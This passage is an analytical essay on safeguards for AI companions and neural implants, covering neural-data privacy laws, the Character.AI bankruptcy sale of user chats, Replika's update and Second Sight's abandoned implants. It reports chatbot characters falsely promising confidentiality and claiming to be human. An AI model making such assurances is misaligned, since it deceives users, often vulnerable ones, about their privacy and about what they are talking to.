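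The keyword gives the user a control she can test herself. She can think a sentence without the keyword and see whether anything appears on the screen, instead of relying on a policy that says "we decode only what you intend to say". One error in 80 may still be too many. If the system wrongly unlocked that often, a person with 400 separate trains of thought in a day would unlock it by accident about five times. The lock may also work worse for other people. In an earlier study of two people, *Representation of internal speech by single neurons in human supramarginal gyrus*, live decoding of eight imagined words was 79% accurate for one and 23% for the other, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

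The keyword lock controls only the system's output. The electrodes keep recording because the software has to detect the keyword, and a company could store the signals and decode them years later with better software. The lock therefore protects the user from embarrassing accidental output but not from a dishonest maker. Kunz's participants had a cruder safeguard against unwanted recording, because their implants sent signals through a cable that anyone in the room could unplug. A wireless implant would need a switch that cuts power to the recording circuit, and an independent engineer to confirm that it does.

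### What the rules on neural data require

Consumers can already buy headbands that record brain activity through the skin, usually for meditation or sleep. *Safeguarding Brain Data* (Genser, Damianos and Yuste, 2024) reviewed the privacy policies of 30 companies that sell such products. The review was written for the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for legal protection of brain data. According to *Neurotechnology privacy*, a summary by the privacy software company TrustArc, 29 of the companies reserved the right to transfer brain data to others, only five promised to tell users about a breach, and fewer than a fifth mentioned encryption.

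TrustArc presents the first figure as the share of companies that "share brain data", which is an overstatement because a company can reserve the right to share data and never do so. Two years after the review, Open Knowledge Foundation's *The neurotech booth at RightsCon that never happened* (2026) still found ambiguous policies and companies that reserved the right to use the data for secondary purposes.

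In the United States, Colorado and California amended their privacy laws in 2024 to treat neural data as sensitive, and Montana and Connecticut passed amendments on neural data in 2025. Colorado requires consent and a written risk assessment, but its definition covers only data that companies use or intend to use to identify people. California lets consumers see their data, have it deleted and limit some of its uses.

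UNESCO's 194 member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls on governments to protect mental privacy and warns about products that influence behaviour or foster dependency, according to CADE's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology*. It also calls for oversight and evidence-based evaluation. But it is not legally binding, as Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* notes.

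| Document | What it demands of a company | What somebody can check |
|---|---|---|
| Company's own policy | Whatever the company chose to promise | The wording |
| Colorado's law | Consent and a written risk assessment | The attorney general can ask to see the assessment |
| California's law | Access, deletion and limits on use, on request | A user can compare her copy with what she remembers recording |
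| UNESCO's recommendation | Nothing binding | Whether her government has acted on it |

The state laws thus produce some records that outsiders can examine, but none of these documents requires a company to show that its headband sends only the data listed in its policy. Testers could monitor the headband's network traffic to learn where the data goes and how much is sent. Encryption would hide the contents, so a useful rule would require companies to let testers decrypt traffic from the testers' own devices.

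### Limits, logs, breaks and switches

A user whose judgement may change can still draw on judgements that the system hasn't affected: her own from before she started using it, someone else's, or her own after a break. The case for these remedies rests more on reasoning than on trials.

**Limits set in advance.** Before installing a companion, a user can decide how much to spend on it and what would make her delete it. Before surgery, a patient can write down which changes in herself she would find unacceptable. These limits work best when someone other than the maker enforces them, as a bank does with a spending cap, or when they are built into the hardware, like a maximum current. But people sometimes change their minds for good reasons. A patient who can walk again may want a bolder life than she imagined when she used a wheelchair and had no experience of such a life. Crossing a limit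 should therefore usually trigger a delay and a conversation with her doctor. Only dangers such as excessive current should be barred absolutely.

Someone other than the user should be able to read the logs of a companion or neural interface, because the user may not notice a harmful change. Suppose that 90% of patients whose personality is unchanged report no change, but so do 75% of those with a harmful change. The patient's report then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. If a relative would report no change in 80% of the unchanged cases and 30% of the harmful ones, the relative's report has a ratio of about 2.7. Starting from a 0.6 probability that nothing is wrong, the patient's report raises it to about 0.64, while the relative's raises it to 0.80. Relatives miss things too, so a clinician should also see facts that don't depend on anyone's impression, such as every change to the stimulator's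 settings. For a companion, a friend could see the hours and money spent, but sharing the conversations would destroy the privacy the user wanted.

**Periods without the system.** Two weeks without a companion would let its user judge it when she is less under its influence. How much she misses it is a poor measure, because in Kirk's trial people grew sadder at parting from the warm chatbots even as they liked them less. She would learn more from whether she slept better or saw more of her friends. A break from a brain stimulator is riskier because symptoms may return quickly, so a doctor has to supervise it and may only be able to lower the current. If the patient and her family agreed beforehand not to know which weeks had the lower setting, their diaries would help to show whether the stimulator or the disease had caused a change.

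**An off switch** protects the user only if it works without the maker's cooperation and she is willing to press it. The people who lingered after saying goodbye had an "End Conversation" button in front of them. A companion's switch should therefore close the conversation at once, with no last message. A stimulator's switch may have to reduce the current gradually, and if it works by radio, it needs protection from strangers, as researchers' attack on a heart implant showed. The patient's doctor should have a second switch, and the patient should agree before surgery to rules for when the doctor may use it against her wishes.

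## When the system, its owner or its terms change

An audit provides evidence about a system on the day it was examined, but a user may keep confiding in her AI companion for years. Suppose an audit raises her confidence that the company keeps its contract to 0.82, and each year there is a 10% chance that a new owner, new terms or financial trouble will end the company's compliance. After three years, her confidence should have fallen to about 0.60, its level before the audit.

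Over the same three years, she has more and more to lose. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* reports that Character.AI users talk to fictional characters for weeks or months and that the company stores every exchange. A leak might expose only a bad joke in the first week but might end a marriage by the third year. As the possible loss grows, she needs more confidence to justify using the companion. Leaving also gets harder, because she usually can't take its memory of her to a competitor. If she does leave, what she has already confided may stay on the company's servers.

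### Promises, duties and technical limits

What happens to her chats when something changes depends on why the company was keeping the contract in the first place.

A company's promise, such as "We don't sell your chats," lasts as long as the people in charge choose to keep it, and a takeover may replace those people.

A company keeps its legal duties because a court or regulator could punish it for breaking them. A new owner has to obey the same laws, but the threat of punishment weakens when a company is about to disappear. If its debts already exceed its assets, its creditors will bear much of the cost of any fine.

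A technical limit holds because the company lacks the data or the power it would need to break the contract. No owner can sell a chat that the company never received or has already erased, along with every copy. But whoever controls the app can often remove the limit for future chats by releasing an update that collects what the old version didn't.

One sentence in a privacy policy can work in all three ways. "We delete chats after 30 days" is a promise about future chats, which regulators may be able to enforce, as they did with BetterHelp's promise of privacy. For chats the company has already deleted, the sentence describes a technical limit, and only that limit is sure to survive a sale.

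### The Character.AI bankruptcy

*DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports, citing a court filing, that Character.AI had about 12 million monthly active users in October 2026, who typically spent two hours a day on it. At least seven families had sued the company over suicides or other harm to users' mental health, and the lawsuits hastened its financial decline. It filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12. According to the court notice in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), it wanted to sell or license all or most of its assets "free and clear" of other people's claims.

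On October 27 the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies told the court that when users asked whether their conversations were private, the chatbot had called itself a "safe, confidential space" and said it would share nothing without their explicit permission. The office found the company's privacy policy "ambiguous". In parts of the policy the company warned that it might disclose personal information, and the policy allowed it to transfer that information if the business was sold.

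The company had updated this policy on July 1, while it was already looking for a buyer. US bankruptcy law restricts the sale of personal data if, on the day a company files, its policy forbids transferring the data to outsiders. Congress added the rule in 2005, after Toysmart, a failed online toy shop, tried to sell customer records it had promised never to share. A company can therefore weaken the restriction by loosening its policy before it files. Whether Character.AI did so depends on what its earlier policies allowed. The Justice Department office asked the company to produce those policies and to show how it had told users about the changes.

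The company argued that its policy already permitted the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). On October 30 the judge encouraged it to consider a privacy ombudsman but didn't require one. The court later ordered the appointment at the urging of a coalition of states, according to Nguyen's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026) for Oregon's Department of Justice. The ombudsman, data privacy expert Lucy Thomson, advises the court on how a sale would affect users, but the judge decides.

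In mid-November, Character.AI chose an opening bidder for the app and the chats, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day. Rijo (2026) describes their contract in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. Character.AI gave the buyer assurances about users' consent and age checks, but these expired when the sale closed, and the buyer did not commit to any privacy or safety rules after that. The contract also required a court order that would transfer the chats without anyone's further consent.

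Forty-two attorneys general objected to Character.AI's plan to auction users' private chats, and the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) sets out their case. The sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million belonging to minors. The data linked each chat to a profile, an internet address and any risk score the company had given the user. The buyer could ignore deletion requests and resell the data, yet the privacy policy had told users that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, adds that the archive includes conversations with "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm and suicidal thoughts. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt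 Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, the judge accepted the opening bid on condition that the company name the bidder's backer, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction on December 1 with a bid that Character.ai valued at over $32 million. The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won a separate license to some of Character.ai's intellectual property for $20 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denied that this was "a sale of user data to a data buyer". It said that the buyer would keep the platform running and that chats would move so that users could still reach them. It also said that the buyer would not receive accounts of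 users under 18 or data associated with them. As of December 5, the court had not ruled on the sale, which it was due to consider on December 7 and 8.

Leaving out minors' accounts is a real concession that the states had asked for, but it may miss children who gave a false age. The company stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats in 2025 (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*), which gave them a reason to claim to be older. The sale also includes the AI models, which the company trains on users' conversations. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, points out that deleting a chat doesn't remove what a model has retained from it. In 2022 the Federal Trade Commission dealt with this problem by requiring the weight-loss company WW International to destroy models built on young children's data.

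The company's description of the buyer is weaker evidence, because a firm that wanted to run the platform and one that wanted to mine the archive would both talk about continuity. Adults therefore need a court order that binds the buyer. The judge can still block the transfer or attach conditions, so Calli Schroeder, a lawyer quoted in EPIC's *AI Weekly*, goes too far in describing bankruptcy as a way to "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge". Even so, the cash price is less than $1.20 per US account, including the app, the brand and the models. Many users would probably pay more than that to have their chats destroyed, but they have no practical way to bid together.

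### A chatbot's word about itself

Character.AI's characters have made other assurances. Jones cites a test by two consumer groups in which a "therapist" promised that anything the tester shared "stays just between you and me". Phillips, a legal scholar, describes in *The Ticker Tape* asking several characters in November 2026 whether they were human. One playing Oscar Wilde replied, "I am quite human, I assure you".

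A language model produces text that fits the conversation. A model playing a therapist will tend to generate promises of confidentiality because therapists make them, but it normally has no access to the company's contracts or to the list of employees who can open the database. Chatbots from a discreet company and a careless one would give much the same assurance, so the assurance has a likelihood ratio close to 1. An admission that conversations are not confidential would be little better as evidence, since the model could have generated that without any basis too. If the company has put the facts into the model's instructions, the reply only restates the privacy policy.

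Such replies may still have legal force. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Character.AI could object that everyone knows its Oscar Wilde character is fictional, but that defence is weaker for a character labelled as a therapist, whose users may be in no state to treat it as a game. A company could easily have its software answer every privacy question with a fixed, accurate text.

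### A changed companion and an abandoned implant

In February 2023 Luka, the company behind the companion app Replika, removed erotic role-play, which some subscribers had paid for. Italy's data protection authority had ordered Luka that month to stop processing Italians' data, partly because the app did too little to keep children out. Users suffered a loss without any sale or leak, as companions that had been affectionate one evening became evasive the next. In March, after protests, Luka restored the old behaviour for users who had joined before February.

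De Freitas and colleagues studied users' reactions in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), using Reddit posts and experiments. Many users felt that the update had replaced their companion with a different one, and those who did were more likely to mourn the original and to value the new version less. Grief was probably less common among users overall than on Reddit, because contented users had little reason to post. Some users had complained of uninvited sexual advances, and the update may have been a relief to them.

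Second Sight, a Californian company, made retinal implants that gave some blind people a crude form of vision. A camera in a pair of glasses fed a processor worn on the body, which controlled 60 electrodes on the retina. More than 350 people received the company's implants. The company stopped making them in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in 2020. Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2022 that patients could no longer count on repairs or spare parts. One patient, Jeroen Perk, broke his processor and had to find a replacement through his own contacts.

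When the processor fails, a patient loses her artificial sight but still has the implant in her eye, and removing it requires another operation. The FDA approved the device in 2013 after reviewing its safety and probable benefit. She would also have needed to know whether the company could afford to look after her for twenty years, which neither that review nor an audit of the software would have shown.

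### Safeguards against each kind of change

Character.AI's archive may continue to exist after the company that collected it is gone, and Second Sight stopped supporting its implants while patients still had them. Safeguards against one of these problems often do nothing to prevent the other.

| Safeguard | New owner or terms | Unwanted update | End of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion on a schedule | Strong for chats already gone | None | None |
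| Storage only the user can unlock | Strong until an update weakens it | None | She keeps her data but needs software to read it |
| Notice and a right to refuse | Good if refusal also deletes old data | Good while the old version runs | Time to prepare |
| Published change log | Shows new terms | Shows what changed | Little |
| Code and parts in escrow | Little | Might allow a return to the old version | Good if someone can use them |
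| Support fund | None | None | Strong while the money lasts |

**Deletion** protects users because the harm an exposure could do grows as chats accumulate. Suppose each year of chats adds one unit of potential harm to a user's archive, and each year there is a 5% chance that some event exposes the whole archive. Over ten years her expected harm is about 2 units if the company keeps everything, and about 0.4 if it deletes each chat after a year. The drawback is that her companion remembers less. A court can also stop a company from deleting chats. In 2025 a judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, and the order lasted for months.

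If only the user's device holds the key to her stored chats, a buyer of the company can't read them. But the company can usually still read each new message as it arrives. A new owner could also release a version of the app that copies the key, so outsiders need to be able to inspect each release, as they can with logs of server software. If the user loses the key, nobody can recover her companion's memory.

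The value of notice depends on what happens to people who ignore it, as most will. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Smalley that customers should at the very least have to opt into a sale of their data. Under that rule, a user who didn't respond would not have her data sold, though she might return after a long absence to find her companion gone. A sale with fewer accounts would also bring a lower price, leaving less for creditors, who may include people the company has harmed. That seems acceptable, since being owed money by a company doesn't entitle creditors to what its users confided.

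With a change log, Replika's users could have learned what had happened without piecing it together from one another's posts, but the log would not have prevented their loss.

With escrow, an independent party holds the source code, design files and perhaps spare parts, and releases them if the maker fails. The patients who built their own insulin systems show that a skilled community can maintain medical software. An eye implant is harder to maintain, because somebody has to manufacture the parts and take responsibility for their safety. Escrow therefore works best alongside a fund that the company's creditors can't claim. If supporting one patient cost $2,000 a year, an invented figure, twenty years would cost $40,000, on top of the roughly $150,000 that Second Sight charged for its device. Insurers might object to paying this, but without a fund the cost falls on the patient.

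### The cost of refusing security updates

A right to refuse every update would have let Replika's users keep the companions they knew, but it would also let people keep software with known security flaws. Attackers can learn where a flaw is from the published patch, and AI has made known flaws easier to exploit. If an unpatched flaw had a 2% chance of being exploited each month, the chance over a year would be about 22%.

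Updates carry their own risks, especially for devices inside the body. When the FDA announced the repair for 465,000 pacemakers in 2017, it warned that, based on earlier updates, about 0.003% of the devices, or about 14, might stop working completely. Hackers were not known to have harmed any patient through the flaw, so patients who depended on their pacemakers for every heartbeat had good reason to discuss the timing with their doctors, and to have the update done where staff could keep their hearts beating if the pacemaker failed.

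Companies can avoid much of the conflict by releasing security repairs separately from changes in behaviour. A user would have to accept a repair that stops strangers from reading her chats, but could keep her companion's old personality for, say, a year while she decided whether to stay. Maintaining old versions costs money, so the right to keep one can't last forever. It also shouldn't cover a health agent whose old version recommends a dangerous dose.

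It is sometimes unclear whether an update repairs a system or redesigns it. Luka could have presented the removal of erotic role-play as protection for children, and some of its adult users would still have called it a breach of contract. If the company alone decides what counts as a security update, it can give any change that label. An outside reviewer should therefore check the label, and the company should publish the reason for any update that users can't refuse.
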